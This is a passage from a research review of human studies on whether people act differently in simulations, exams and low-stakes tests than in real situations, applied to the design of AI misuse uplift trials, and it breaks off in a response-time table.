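| Ability minus demands, after | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| Anxiety, before | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Anxiety, after | 33.5 | 36.7 |

The clinicians felt less able to meet the demands of the simulated emergencies than those of the real ones, even though they rated the scenarios as realistic. The differences in perceived ability minus perceived demands were statistically significant. The differences in anxiety were not, although the paper's abstract reports higher anxiety in the simulations. The fast fluctuations in heartbeat shrank by a similar amount in both settings and were unrelated to whether a clinician saw an event as a threat. From the heart recordings alone, a researcher could have concluded that the two experiences were alike.

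The statistical tests of the ratings treated repeated events from the same 12 people as independent, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. The heartbeat measure was closer to normal 20 minutes after a simulation than after a real emergency, but the simulations ended with a supportive discussion that real emergencies usually lack. Peek and colleagues think this discussion may have helped people recover.

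### Pilots in simulators and aircraft

Aircraft pose a problem that hospitals do not, because forces during flight can affect a pilot's body even when the pilot is not afraid. Turning and climbing press the pilot into the seat with a force measured in G, or multiples of normal gravity.

Veltman (2002), in *A comparative study of psychophysiological reactions during simulator and real flight*, measured participants during pilot selection tests, so they had good reason to try hard in both the simulator and the aircraft. Heart rate, heart-rate variability and breathing rate were similar in the two settings. Cortisol did not change in the simulator but rose greatly after the real flight. Veltman thought G-forces were the most likely cause, and concluded that mental effort does not affect cortisol. Danger could also have raised it, since only the real flight could injure anyone, and the comparison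 cannot separate the effects of danger and G-forces.

Experienced fighter pilots showed a much larger difference. Fuentes-García, Clemente-Suárez and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Real and Simulated Flights on Psychophysiological Response of Military Pilots*, had 12 Spanish Air Force pilots fly the same 45-minute combat mission in an F-5 jet and in a simulator. Their heart rates averaged 94 beats per minute in the jet and 71 in the simulator, but the changes in their reported anxiety did not differ significantly. Worry fell significantly after the real flight, which the researchers attribute in part to the risk and responsibility of flying a real aircraft. But average worry scores before the two flights were almost the same, at 6.92 for the jet and 7.00 for the simulator, so physical strain is a simpler explanation for the difference in heart rate.

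Flying gently reduces that strain. In *Heart-rate responses to real and simulated BA Hawk MK 51 flight* (Ylonen et al., 1997), ten Finnish military pilots flew a mission that kept forces below 2 G, and their average heart rate did not differ significantly between the jet and the simulator. The timing differed, however, much as it did for Baker's anesthetists. In the simulator, heart rate dropped during the initial approach and stayed at or below its takeoff level during landing. In the jet, it did not drop after takeoff, and the final approach was the most demanding phase. All ten pilots flew the simulator first, so practice may account for some of these differences.

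G-forces are unlikely to explain every difference, though. *Comparison of Cardiac Activity and Subjective Measures During Virtual Reality and Real Aircraft Flight* compared ten pilots flying ordinary circuits in a light aircraft and in a virtual-reality simulator on a moving platform. Their heart rates averaged about 20 beats per minute higher in the aircraft, even though such flying puts little extra force on the body. The difference may be due to the danger of real flight, or to the extra work of dealing with wind and other aircraft.

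### Fear of failing and fear of harm

A resident in an emergency room may fear that her patient will die. In Quilici's exam, no patient could die, but an instructor watched throughout and decided whether she passed. Both situations can raise her heart rate, so a raised heart rate alone does not show whether she fears for a patient or fears failing.

Equal average heart rates can hide different causes of stress, as some invented figures show. Suppose that in a real emergency, concern for the patient raises a doctor's heart rate by 20 beats per minute and a supervisor's presence raises it by another five. In a simulated emergency, the mannequin's condition adds five and the examiner's presence adds 20. The total increase is 25 in both cases. If the supervisor and examiner leave, the increase drops to 20 in the real emergency but to five in the simulation.

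Telling people they are not being assessed may not remove the effect of an examiner's presence. Peek and colleagues gave their clinicians this assurance, but a senior member of the medical team still ran the simulations. In real emergencies, the clinicians were effectively unobserved apart from the heart monitor. Peek and colleagues cite earlier research in which student paramedics regarded every simulation as some kind of assessment, whatever its official purpose.

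Experiments also suggest that taking part in a simulation can itself be stressful. In *The effects of active (hot-seat) versus observer roles during simulation-based training*, a randomized trial, cortisol rose in the first session among the 18 people in the active role and fell slightly among the 19 who observed. *Stress responses in high-fidelity simulation and standard simulation training among medical students* compared elaborate emergency scenarios with simple practice of procedures among 148 students. According to the literature review *Too stressed to think*, the students' stress came from being in a simulation at all, not from the complexity of the task.

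Observation does not always cause stress, however. Oriot, Trigolet and Kessler (2020), in *Stress*, asked 33 residents to rate their stress from 0 to 10 while they performed a lumbar puncture, which uses a needle to take fluid from around the spinal cord. The residents reported no stress with the training model, even though a supervisor scored them, but significantly more with real patients. They had already practiced to a required standard, so they may have had little reason to fear the supervisor's judgment.

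Researchers could separate the two fears by randomly assigning people to the same simulation with or without an examiner. If removing the examiner removed most of the stress, assessment would be the likely cause. They would need a similar comparison in the real setting, which is harder to arrange because trainees who treat real patients need supervision.

### From similar stress to similar decisions

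Two equally stressed people may make different choices because they are trying to avoid different things. A trainee who is afraid of failing may carry out every step on the examiner's checklist, but with a real patient she may skip a minor step or call a senior colleague sooner. The same problem would arise in an uplift trial that monitored heart rate. A volunteer who feared looking incompetent might have the same pulse as a misuser who feared arrest, but only the misuser would have a reason to avoid a traceable purchase.

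Bodily stress may not indicate who is making the decisions. In *Acute stress in residents playing different roles during emergency simulations* (Dias and Scalabrini-Neto, 2017), 16 residents played either doctors or nurses in simulated emergencies. Heart rate rose in both roles, by a median of 70.5% for the doctors and 53.0% for the nurses. The difference was not statistically significant in this small study.

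AGARD's *Human Behaviour in High Stress Situations in Aerospace Operations* (1989) contains the papers from a NATO symposium. Most of the symposium's research on stressful events came from simulators. According to the evaluation report, the symposium did not settle whether people make very different decisions in simulators. The evaluator found it hard to believe that simulator stress was not real enough to trigger basic patterns of behavior, but the report records a complaint from the discussion that mistakes in simulators did not carry severe enough penalties.

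To test the link properly, researchers would need to record stress and decisions in both settings. Quilici, Baker and Peek compared stress but not the quality of people's choices. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work in which less stressed people performed better in simulated crises, but a correlation within simulations cannot show whether the same people would make the same choices with real patients.

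Oriot and colleagues came closer, because they recorded performance as well as stress in both settings. The residents' average checklist scores were almost the same with the model (5.50 out of 6) as with patients (5.42). But with patients, they obtained a sample without too much blood in it significantly less often. Stress may have made their hands less steady in ways the checklist did not capture. But unlike the model, real children move and vary in anatomy, so the success rate might have been lower even if the residents had been calm.

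## Announced and unannounced tests of the same people

Real patients differ from plastic models in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of knowing that a case is simulated. A better comparison uses standardized patients, who are actors trained to present the same illness in the same way every time. They can appear in an exam or visit a doctor's clinic unannounced. If a doctor treats the same case differently in the two settings, the difference can't be due to the illness. This design comes closest to isolating the effect of knowing about a test, although exams also differ from ordinary work in other ways.

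### Dutch doctors in their practices and in an exam

For *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (1991), Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues sent actors to general practitioners in the Dutch province of Limburg. The actors pretended to have a headache, diarrhea, a painful shoulder or diabetes that needed a checkup. The doctors had agreed to such visits at least a year earlier but did not know when to expect them. They did not detect an actor in any of the 156 visits.

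Five months later, 34 of the doctors came to a medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different actors. The researchers asked them to do their best, put them under no time pressure, and told them that quality would count rather than quantity. In both settings, the actors recorded what each doctor did, using national standards that divided actions into obligatory, intermediate (harmless but not essential) and superfluous. These are the average totals for the four consultations:

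| | In practice | In the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory actions (maximum 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 |
| Intermediate actions (maximum 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

The doctors took almost 50% more actions in the exam. They covered more of the obligatory actions, but they also took more than twice as many superfluous ones, despite what the researchers had said about quantity. They may have wanted to look thorough to the examiners, or they may have had time for extra questions.

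Doctors' total scores in the exam did not predict their totals in practice (correlation −0.04). With only 34 doctors, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3. Four cases are also too few to measure each doctor precisely, which pushes the correlation toward zero. A modest relationship is therefore still possible, but not the strong one that a licensing exam would need.

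Rethans and colleagues then calculated a score that allowed for consultation time:

efficiency-time score = (obligatory actions / all actions) / minutes

The correlation between exam and practice for this score was 0.45, and 0.77 without the diabetes case. The researchers concluded that an exam can predict practice if it takes efficiency and time into account. But the correlation seems to come mostly from consultation time, since it was 0.49 for time alone and close to zero for efficiency alone. Doctors who were slow in their own practices tended to be slow in the exam too, so the score may reflect habitual pace more than skill.

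The diabetes case also shows that a single unannounced visit can make sensible care look poor. Doctors carried out only 34% of the case's obligatory actions in practice, compared with 58% in the exam, but they explained that they would normally spread the care of a chronic disease over several appointments.

An announced test doesn't always produce higher scores, either. Rethans and van Boven (1987), in *Simulated patients in general practice*, sent actors posing as patients with a urinary tract infection to 48 general practitioners, then gave the same doctors a written version of the case two months later. Overall scores were similar, but a more detailed analysis found that the doctors did better with the actors. They chose more superfluous actions in the written version.

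### The gap between knowing and doing

Many later studies replace the exam with a vignette, a described or acted case in which practitioners say what they would do. The difference between what they say and how they treat unannounced patients is called the know-do gap.

*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) compared what 340 health care practitioners in rural Bihar, India, knew with what they did in practice. Eighty percent of them had no medical degree. They all answered vignettes about a two-year-old with diarrhea and another with pneumonia, and each had an unannounced visit from an actor playing the father of a child with one of the two illnesses. The correct treatment for the diarrhea was oral rehydration salts, which are cheap to make and widely available.

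| Treatment for diarrhea | Vignette | Unannounced visit |
|---|---|---|
| Rehydration salts, with or without other drugs | 72.4% | 17.4% |
| Potentially harmful drugs without the salts | 20.9% | 71.9% |

Most practitioners therefore knew about the salts but did not offer them. Their knowledge was still poor, since only 3.5% described the fully correct treatment, without unnecessary drugs, in the vignette. None provided it in the visits.

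For pneumonia, Mohanan and colleagues found little difference in correct drug treatment, which was slightly more common in the visits (13.0%) than in the vignettes (8.8%). But 21% of practitioners gave the father no treatment in the visits, compared with 5% in the vignettes. Including them, about 64% of practitioners offered antibiotics in the visits, compared with about 84% in the vignettes. Some may have had good reason to withhold treatment, since the sick child was not there. A third of the practitioners asked the father to bring the child in.

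Tuberculosis studies found similarly large gaps. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that providers were more likely to recommend appropriate tests in a vignette than to order them for an unannounced patient with the same case, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi. Asking people to behave normally may not close the gap. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, researchers told providers to proceed with a vignette as they would with a real patient, but still used the answers to measure knowledge and the unannounced visits to measure practice.

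Vignettes also change the task, because the practitioner only describes what he would do, such as examining the chest, and faces no father who may want stronger medicine. Over half of the unqualified practitioners in Bihar sold drugs, so they may have profited from prescribing more of them during actual visits. An uplift study that grades written plans has the same weakness, because describing a step is easier than carrying it out.

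### Time pressure, order and detection

Doctors in the Dutch exam had more time, which could explain most of their extra work. They performed about 1.4 actions per minute in practice and 1.5 in the exam. At their pace in practice, the longer consultations would have produced about 24 of the 27 extra actions. But the doctors may have taken longer in the exam because they wanted to do more, rather than because a busy waiting room had held them back in practice. Rethans and colleagues suggested repeating the exam under time pressure, which would help settle the question.

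Workload is a weaker explanation in Bihar. The practitioners saw about 17 to 20 patients a day, and averaged 1.6 minutes with the father of the child with diarrhea and 2.9 minutes with the other. At three minutes each, 20 patients would take an hour, so unless most patients arrived at once, the practitioners had time to ask more questions. Those who worked ten more hours a week asked a smaller share of the essential questions, but only by two or three percentage points.

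The order of the tests is harder to balance. Researchers usually send the actor first and give the vignette later, as *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* describes. The reverse order could alert doctors to the case. But if the announced test always comes second, doctors may do better on it because they have met the case before. This probably mattered little in Limburg, where none of the doctors could recall the actors who had visited them.

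Doctors who recognize an actor may start to behave as if they were in an exam. Suppose a share *d* of them do so, and the rest behave normally. Then:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − *d*)

Three reports in the systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* gave detection rates of about 3%. At that rate, a true gap of 57 percentage points would appear as 55. But doctors may not voice their suspicions. *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine* counted the detection rate as zero because no doctor voiced any. Unspoken suspicion would usually make the measured gap too small, as would general wariness among doctors who have agreed to be visited at some point.

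### Doctors with an observer in the room

In the Dutch exam, the doctors knew both that the patients were actors and that someone was assessing them. Studies in the Arusha region of Tanzania changed only whether the doctors knew they were being assessed. Doctors there treated their usual patients, first alone and then with a doctor from the research team in the room.

For *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, Leonard and Masatu (2006) interviewed patients as they left their consultations. The Hawthorne effect is a change in behavior caused by being observed. The quality of care that patients reported was steady until the research team arrived, when it rose by 13 percentage points. It then fell back to about its earlier level by the 10th to 15th consultation.

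Leonard and Masatu's follow-up paper, *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap* (2008), reports that unobserved colleagues at the same facilities did not change significantly. The time of day or a change in patients is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise. This part of the research included only 12 observed doctors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the patients were real throughout, which means an effect of this kind does not require a fake patient. The observers gave no feedback and had told the doctors that the research would not affect them.

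Observation led doctors at one organization to do less. They ordered fewer laboratory tests when the observer first arrived, then gradually ordered more. The head of one of the organization's facilities later said that it had asked doctors to use more tests. Leonard and Masatu think the doctors were uncomfortable following this policy in front of a colleague. If so, they were adjusting their behavior to what a colleague would approve of.

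### Security testers who expected deception

Expecting a trick within a test can also change behavior. In *The Tularosa Study*, Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues recruited more than 130 professional security testers, whose job is to attack computer networks with the owner's permission. Each spent a day looking for weaknesses in a network of 50 computers. Some of the networks also contained 50 decoys, which looked like real computers but could not be broken into. The researchers warned some participants with decoys and some without that there might be deception on the network.

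All participants knew from their contract that the network was simulated. The experiment therefore shows how people who know they are in a test respond to a hint about what it contains, but not how they would treat a network they believed was real.

Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analyzed 123 of the testers. The warning made a clear difference among the 60 whose networks contained decoys:

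| With decoys present | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes before first contact with a decoy | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Average number of decoys chosen as targets with a common attack tool | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Testers who tried to log in to a decoy | 22 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think that many warned testers went looking for the deception. One wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception." They take the smaller number of login attempts as a sign of slower progress, though greater caution could have the same effect. They also suggest that testers may have felt less need for caution because nothing real was at stake. A real intruder would have more reason to avoid a trap than to hunt for it.

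Without decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, although some testers blamed their failures on deception that was not there. The warning may have been too weak to test the idea properly. Warned testers averaged 3.21 on a five-point scale of belief in deception, which was not significantly different from the others' 2.58. The decoys changed belief much more. The researchers also compared the groups on many measures and left out most non-significant results for lack of space, so some of the weaker findings could be due to chance.

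### Best performance and usual performance

*Competence and performance* (1990) defines competence as what a doctor is capable of doing, and performance as what the doctor does in day-to-day practice. A later model from Rethans and others treats performance as the product of competence, personal influences such as health, and features of the workplace such as the time available. Leonard and Masatu express a similar idea in a formula:

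*q* = *λ* × *θ*

Here *θ* is the best care a doctor can give, *q* is the care the doctor actually gives, and *λ* is a fraction that rises with scrutiny. In Leonard and Masatu's study, the average doctor provided about 50% of the recommended questions and examinations, and about 60% when the team arrived. If 60% was the doctor's best, *λ* was normally about 0.83 (50/60). Leonard and Masatu assume that doctors reach *θ* when observed, but a nervous or uninterested doctor might not. Volunteers in an uplift trial might also fall short of their best, especially if the result has no consequences for them.

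A misuse estimate may need either quantity, depending on its purpose. To learn whether an AI system would enable a determined novice to carry out an attack, researchers need to know the best that novices can do with the system. To predict how many attacks would succeed, they need to know how misusers usually behave, including how often they make careless mistakes or give up.

Researchers cannot measure this in the natural way, with an unannounced test of misusers, because they cannot send actors to people they have not identified. Decoys on the open internet come closer to such a test, since real attackers encounter them without warning. But Ferguson-Walter and colleagues point out that researchers cannot control these encounters or interview the attackers.

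Measuring best rather than usual performance also changes the uplift ratio if the two groups fall short of their best by different proportions. If an AI system helps people persist, for example, those who have it might usually achieve 80% of their best success rate, and those without it only 40%. The ratio for usual performance would then be twice the ratio for best performance. The ratio for usual performance could also be the lower of the two. A chatbot that reminded the practitioners in Bihar about rehydration salts could improve their vignette answers but might change their practice little, because most of them already knew about the salts and did not offer them.

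## Experiments on whether people act differently when no one can be hurt

The Dutch doctors who treated actors in an exam knew that they could not harm a patient. Psychologists have studied the effect of knowing this by giving people a chance to hurt someone and varying or measuring whether they believe the harm is real. Some experiments suggest that people are more willing to cause harm when they think it is fake, while others suggest the opposite. The results seem to depend partly on what participants stand to gain.

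### Snakes, acid and trust in the experimenter

Rowland (1939) and Young (1952) reported that hypnotized people would reach for dangerous snakes and throw acid at an assistant. Almost everyone Rowland asked without hypnosis refused to go near the snake, so hypnosis seemed to be responsible. In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) repeated Young's procedure at the University of Sydney with more careful comparison groups. They asked participants to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of concentrated nitric acid with a bare hand, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. An invisible sheet of glass blocked access to the snake, and the experimenters secretly swapped the acid for a harmless liquid before the throw. The coin was in real acid, but participants put their hands in soapy water immediately afterward.

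Five of the six hypnotized people did everything the experimenter asked. But all six people who were only pretending to be hypnotized attempted the same acts. In a third group of six, who were neither hypnotized nor pretending, five attempted both acid tasks, although two of those five refused to touch the snake. The experimenter's manner showed all three groups that he expected them to comply. When he instead showed another six people that he expected them to refuse, three reached for the snake and only one attempted the acid tasks.

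In interviews afterward, participants said they had felt safe because responsible scientists were running the experiment. Some thought the snake had no venom or the liquid was not acid. One thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. Orne and Evans concluded that participants saw the requests as legitimate because they came from the experimenters. On this reading, an apparently reckless act in a laboratory shows trust in the experimenter rather than indifference to danger. That trust was largely justified, since the experimenters had taken precautions.

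Orne and Evans informally asked some faculty colleagues to do the same tasks, and none would even take the coin from the acid. The colleagues may have refused because they were not participants in an experiment. But the experimenters also approached them as if expecting a refusal, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of being a participant. The groups were also small. In addition, people who had just thrown what looked like acid at someone had a reason to say they had known it was safe.

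### Who believed the shocks in Milgram's experiments

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University that they were helping with a study of punishment and learning. An experimenter instructed them to give a "learner" a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one version, 65% of the 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite the learner's screams. Many people have taken this as evidence that ordinary people will obey orders to do terrible things.

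That interpretation assumes the volunteers believed the shocks were real. Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, compared their beliefs with their behavior, but Milgram never published the analysis. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues reanalyzed it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2019). In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who did not. If belief made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

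*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) describes a reanalysis of 656 questionnaires from the experiments. Across all variations of the experiment, 56% of the volunteers refused at some point to continue. Perry told Dolan that those who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to refuse. Dolan also describes an earlier analysis of 91 conversations recorded immediately after the experiments, in which most of the obedient volunteers justified continuing by saying they didn't think the learner was really being harmed.

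These data show a correlation, and how people behaved could have influenced the beliefs they reported. Milgram did not randomly assign people to believe or doubt. They reported their beliefs after the experiment, when someone who had gone to 450 volts would find it comforting to say that he had seen through it. Such excuses could produce the whole pattern even if everyone had been equally convinced at the time. In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) reject the idea that Milgram's volunteers generally disbelieved the shocks. They argue that disbelief cannot easily explain how people behaved in the experiments and their many replications, and that it fits poorly with what the volunteers said about their experience.

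An experiment after Milgram's found signs of stress in people who knew for certain that nobody was being hurt. So the fact that Milgram's volunteers sweated, trembled and stuttered doesn't prove that they believed the shocks were real.

### A virtual victim

Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006), in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, asked 34 people to give shocks to a computer-generated woman in a virtual-reality room. All of them knew she was not real. Twenty-three participants saw and heard her throughout as she grew increasingly distressed, demanded to stop, and finally slumped forward. The other 11 saw her only briefly at the start, then received her answers as text, without protests.

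All 11 people in the text group gave the full 20 shocks, while six of the 23 who could see her stopped early. In groups this small, that difference could be due to chance. But 12 of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11, and this difference was statistically significant. Heart rates also diverged as the test went on:

| Average heart rate (beats per minute) | Visible victim | Text only |
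|---|---|---|
| At rest | 70.2 | 77.7 |
| Start of the test | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| End of the test | 78.0 | 78.7 |

The skin's electrical conductance, which rises with arousal, was higher around the time of the shocks in people who could see the woman. Near the end, she stopped answering. The instructions were to treat silence as a wrong answer, but the people who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before doing so, compared with seven seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question out again. Two participants later admitted that they had stressed the correct answers to help her.

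Slater and colleagues distinguish between explicitly knowing that the woman was not real and implicitly sensing that she was suffering. One participant had to keep reminding herself that nobody was being hurt. The experiment therefore shows that people sometimes act as if a simulation matters even when they know it is one. It does not show that they act as they would with a real person, because neither group thought the woman was real. The groups also differed in whether they could see her and whether she protested, so either could explain the difference in their behavior.

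Comparing these results with Milgram's gives a rough idea of how believing the shocks are real affects obedience. About 74% of the people who could see the virtual woman gave every shock, compared with 65% in Milgram's best-known version, even though Slater's experimenter reminded hesitant participants that they could stop at any time. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar experiment in which only six of 40 male students asked to quit. The paper describes the virtual version as less intense than Milgram's, with higher obedience. These results fit the idea that people are more willing to give shocks when they know the shocks are fake. But the virtual woman also protested less violently than Milgram's actor, which could also have raised obedience.

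Even the students who continued tried to protect the virtual learner by emphasizing the correct word more than a comparison group who read the same words with no learner present. Students who identified more strongly with science helped more and hesitated longer before giving a shock, so people can go along with an experiment and still care about the victim.

### Real and imagined pain for money

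Unlike Milgram's volunteers, participants in *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) could gain money by allowing another person to be hurt. Each of the 20 participants received £20 and faced 20 decisions. Spending £1 canceled a shock to the other person, spending less weakened it, and spending nothing allowed the strongest shock. At the end, participants could multiply whatever they had kept by up to ten. The other person was an actor, and participants watched recordings of him receiving real shocks, believing the video was live. Another 26 people only read a description and said what they would do.

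Participants did more harm when the money and the shocks seemed real, keeping an average of £12.52, compared with £1.53 in the written version. All 20 people in the real version kept some money, while only 7% of people who read the written version said they would. Before the experiment, the researchers described the task to 88 other people, and 74% predicted that participants would do less harm if the situation was real.

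The written version removed the real money as well as the real victim, which may be why its result looks like the reverse of Milgram's. People could choose the kind answer without giving up any real money. They also answered a question about a described situation instead of making 20 separate choices.

FeldmanHall and colleagues then tested three more imaginary versions, each closer to the real one. In the most detailed, 15 people met the other person, felt a sample shock and worked through all 20 decisions, but knew that the money and later shocks were imaginary. The amounts they said they would keep did not differ significantly from the amounts people kept in the real version. The added detail apparently helped people imagine how the money would tempt them.

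The match is encouraging for simulations, but it doesn't prove that real consequences make no difference. If answers varied as much in the imaginary version as in the real one, the comparison could easily have missed a true difference of about £3 in either direction. The imaginary version also removed both the money and the harm. People could have been more generous because no money was at stake and less generous because no one could be hurt, and these effects could cancel out.

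The researchers excluded four people who seriously doubted the real version, then tested whether doubt was related to how much money the rest kept. People with more doubts tended to keep more, the same direction as in Milgram's data, but the correlation of 0.28 was not statistically significant with only 20 participants. The 15 strongest believers still kept an average of £11.75, so disbelief is unlikely to explain the large gap between the real and written versions.

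Virtual reality experiments provide further evidence that presentation can change people's choices even when they know the harm is fake. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews experiments that used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. In one of these experiments, 70% of people pushed him in virtual reality, while 20% endorsed doing so in a survey. No one could die in either version, so belief in real deaths cannot explain the gap. In a study of driving dilemmas, however, choices differed little between virtual reality and an ordinary screen.

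### Five mice or one

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) staged a dilemma of this kind with live animals. Students in Belgium saw two cages wired to a shock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. They had 20 seconds to decide whether to press a button that would redirect a painful shock from the five mice to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students did not know this in advance. Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button, compared with 34% of a smaller group who only read about the choice.

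People were more willing to actively cause harm when it seemed real, as they were in FeldmanHall's experiment. But pressing the button also reduced the number of mice in pain, so this result is weak evidence about selfish or malicious harm.

On average, the students reported having been 55% sure that no shock would come, although only 12 were completely sure. They gave these ratings during a debriefing that also revealed the truth, so hindsight may have affected their answers. The results did not change with how much students doubted the shock. This does not necessarily contradict the Milgram data, because a student who thinks no mouse will suffer has no particular reason to prefer either choice.

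Bostyn and colleagues also found that students' answers to ten written dilemmas did not significantly predict what they did with the live mice, whereas the smaller group's answers did predict their choice in the imaginary version. Critics pointed out that these two findings do not show that the versions differ, and a direct test found no significant difference. Bostyn and Roets accepted this in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), and said that the study had been too small for the direct test. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) did find a link between imagined and real choices. Its participants completed a trolley-style task that determined other participants' payments, and their choices in hypothetical dilemmas four to five years earlier significantly predicted what they did.

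### Restraint and reward

The main comparisons point in different directions:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Milgram's believers and doubters | Doubters gave stronger shocks |
| Milgram's actor and a virtual victim | More people gave every shock to the virtual victim |
| Real version and written description of pain for money | People allowed more pain in the real version |
| Real version and detailed imaginary version | No significant difference |
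| Live mice and imaginary mice | More people redirected the shock when the mice were live |

Part of the disagreement makes sense if a simulation weakens both the reasons to hold back and the reasons to go ahead. As a simplification, suppose that a person continues with a harmful task when:

*G* > *E* + *p* × *H*

Here *G* is what she gains by continuing, *E* is the effort it takes, *H* is how much causing the harm would trouble her if she were sure it was real, and *p* is how strongly she believes it is real, from 0 to 1. Suppose *G* is 10, *E* is 2 and *H* is 12. If she is certain the harm is real, the right side is 14 and she stops. If she only half believes it, the right side is 8 and she continues, so disbelief has made her more willing to harm. But if a simulation sets *p* to 0 and also cuts her gain to 1, she gives up because the gain is now less than the effort.

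Milgram's participants had similar reasons to continue, such as pleasing the experimenter, whether or not they believed the shocks were real, so doubt would mainly weaken their restraint. FeldmanHall's written version removed the real reward as well as the real harm, so people could be generous without giving anything up. This explanation doesn't account for why the detailed imaginary version matched the real one so closely, unless people can imagine rewards and harms vividly enough to respond to both.

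None of these experiments tested whether people persist with a long and difficult task, since giving a shock only requires pressing a button. The lack of a reward should matter more when success requires weeks of failed attempts. But taking part in research can itself be a motive. Orne and Evans describe an informal experiment in which people added up rows of random numbers, then tore each completed page into at least 32 pieces. Their only reason for doing this was that an experimenter had asked, and they kept going until the experimenters lost patience. This kind of obedience could keep a volunteer coming to the laboratory every day, but it might do less to make her think of a new approach after several failures.

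Misusers may differ from volunteers mainly in what they find rewarding. Someone who wants to kill people has little moral restraint even when the harm is real, and may regard the harm as the reward. A volunteer who knows the virus is harmless also feels no guilt, but lacks this motive, so a misuse trial could underestimate how long a committed attacker would persist. The same trial could overestimate a hesitant misuser's chance of success, because he might lose his nerve as the harm became more likely.

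### Why researchers cannot randomize belief in mass harm

The most direct test would randomly assign volunteers to believe either that their work was harmless or that it would help someone commit mass murder, then compare their behavior. No ethics board could approve this, because the researchers would be inviting volunteers to take part in what the volunteers thought was an atrocity, and anyone who continued would have to live with having agreed to it. Telling volunteers the truth beforehand to get their informed consent would destroy the belief the experiment was meant to create.

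Researchers already consider Milgram's much milder deception unacceptable and have looked for substitutes. Some have used virtual victims, and criminologists have used virtual houses to study burglary. Caspar (2021), in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, avoided a cover story by having pairs of volunteers take turns giving each other real but mildly painful shocks. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, restaged Milgram's procedure with 14 professional actors playing characters they had developed. These methods work because the harm is mild or fictional, so they cannot show what people do when they believe that many others will die.

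Smaller deceptions remain possible but contested. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, a commentary on the mouse experiment, Colman, Gold and Pulford objected to deception partly because it might affect future studies. Bostyn and Roets replied that researchers should use it sparingly but that some questions about harm and danger cannot be studied without it. They also argued that participants' suspicion depends on how believable an experiment is, not on whether it deceives them.

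Deception about mass harm would probably fail on that count too. One of FeldmanHall's participants knew about Milgram's fake shocks but assumed that modern rules prohibited such tricks: "I thought you couldn't do that anymore so I knew these shocks were real." That reasoning helped the deception because a university might plausibly allow a mild shock. A volunteer told that she was helping to build a weapon would more likely assume, as the participants in Sydney did, that the researchers would never let it happen.

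Researchers can still vary smaller stakes. They could randomize the size of a completion bonus, or truthfully tell some volunteers that each failure would cost a charity money. Such experiments could show how modest consequences affect effort and caution, but no experiment could check whether the results predict how people would behave if thousands of lives were at stake.

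## Effort when test results carry no consequences

Education researchers can study low stakes more easily because many school tests have no consequences for the person taking them. The best known is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), in which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development tests 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science. Governments take the results seriously, but a pupil gains nothing from a good score. A pupil may score low in mathematics because she doesn't know the material or because she didn't try.

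According to expectancy-value theory, people's effort depends on how much they value doing well and how likely they think they are to succeed. In the theory's simplest form the two multiply, so a pupil will not try if she sees no point in the test or is sure she will fail. Scores therefore reflect effort as well as ability. In an uplift trial, participants with access to an AI system could try harder because they think they are more likely to succeed.

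### Response-time effort

Disengagement means working on a test without real effort. On a multiple-choice test, its clearest sign is a rapid guess, an answer given too quickly for the person to have read and considered the question. On average, rapid guesses make up about 10% of responses in low-stakes tests (Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues, 2026, *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*). Rewards for taking part do not prevent rapid guessing. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) warns that students may click through a survey at random to collect their participation credit.

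Wise and Kong proposed a measure of effort based on response times in 2005. Researchers first set a time threshold for each question. They mark a slower response as solution behavior, meaning that the person appears to have worked on the question, and a response at or below the threshold as a rapid guess. Each person's response-time effort is then:

response-time effort = (questions with solution behavior) / (all questions)

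Here are some invented times for one pupil on a ten-question test:

| Question | Threshold (seconds) | Time taken (seconds) | Marked as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41 | Solution behavior |
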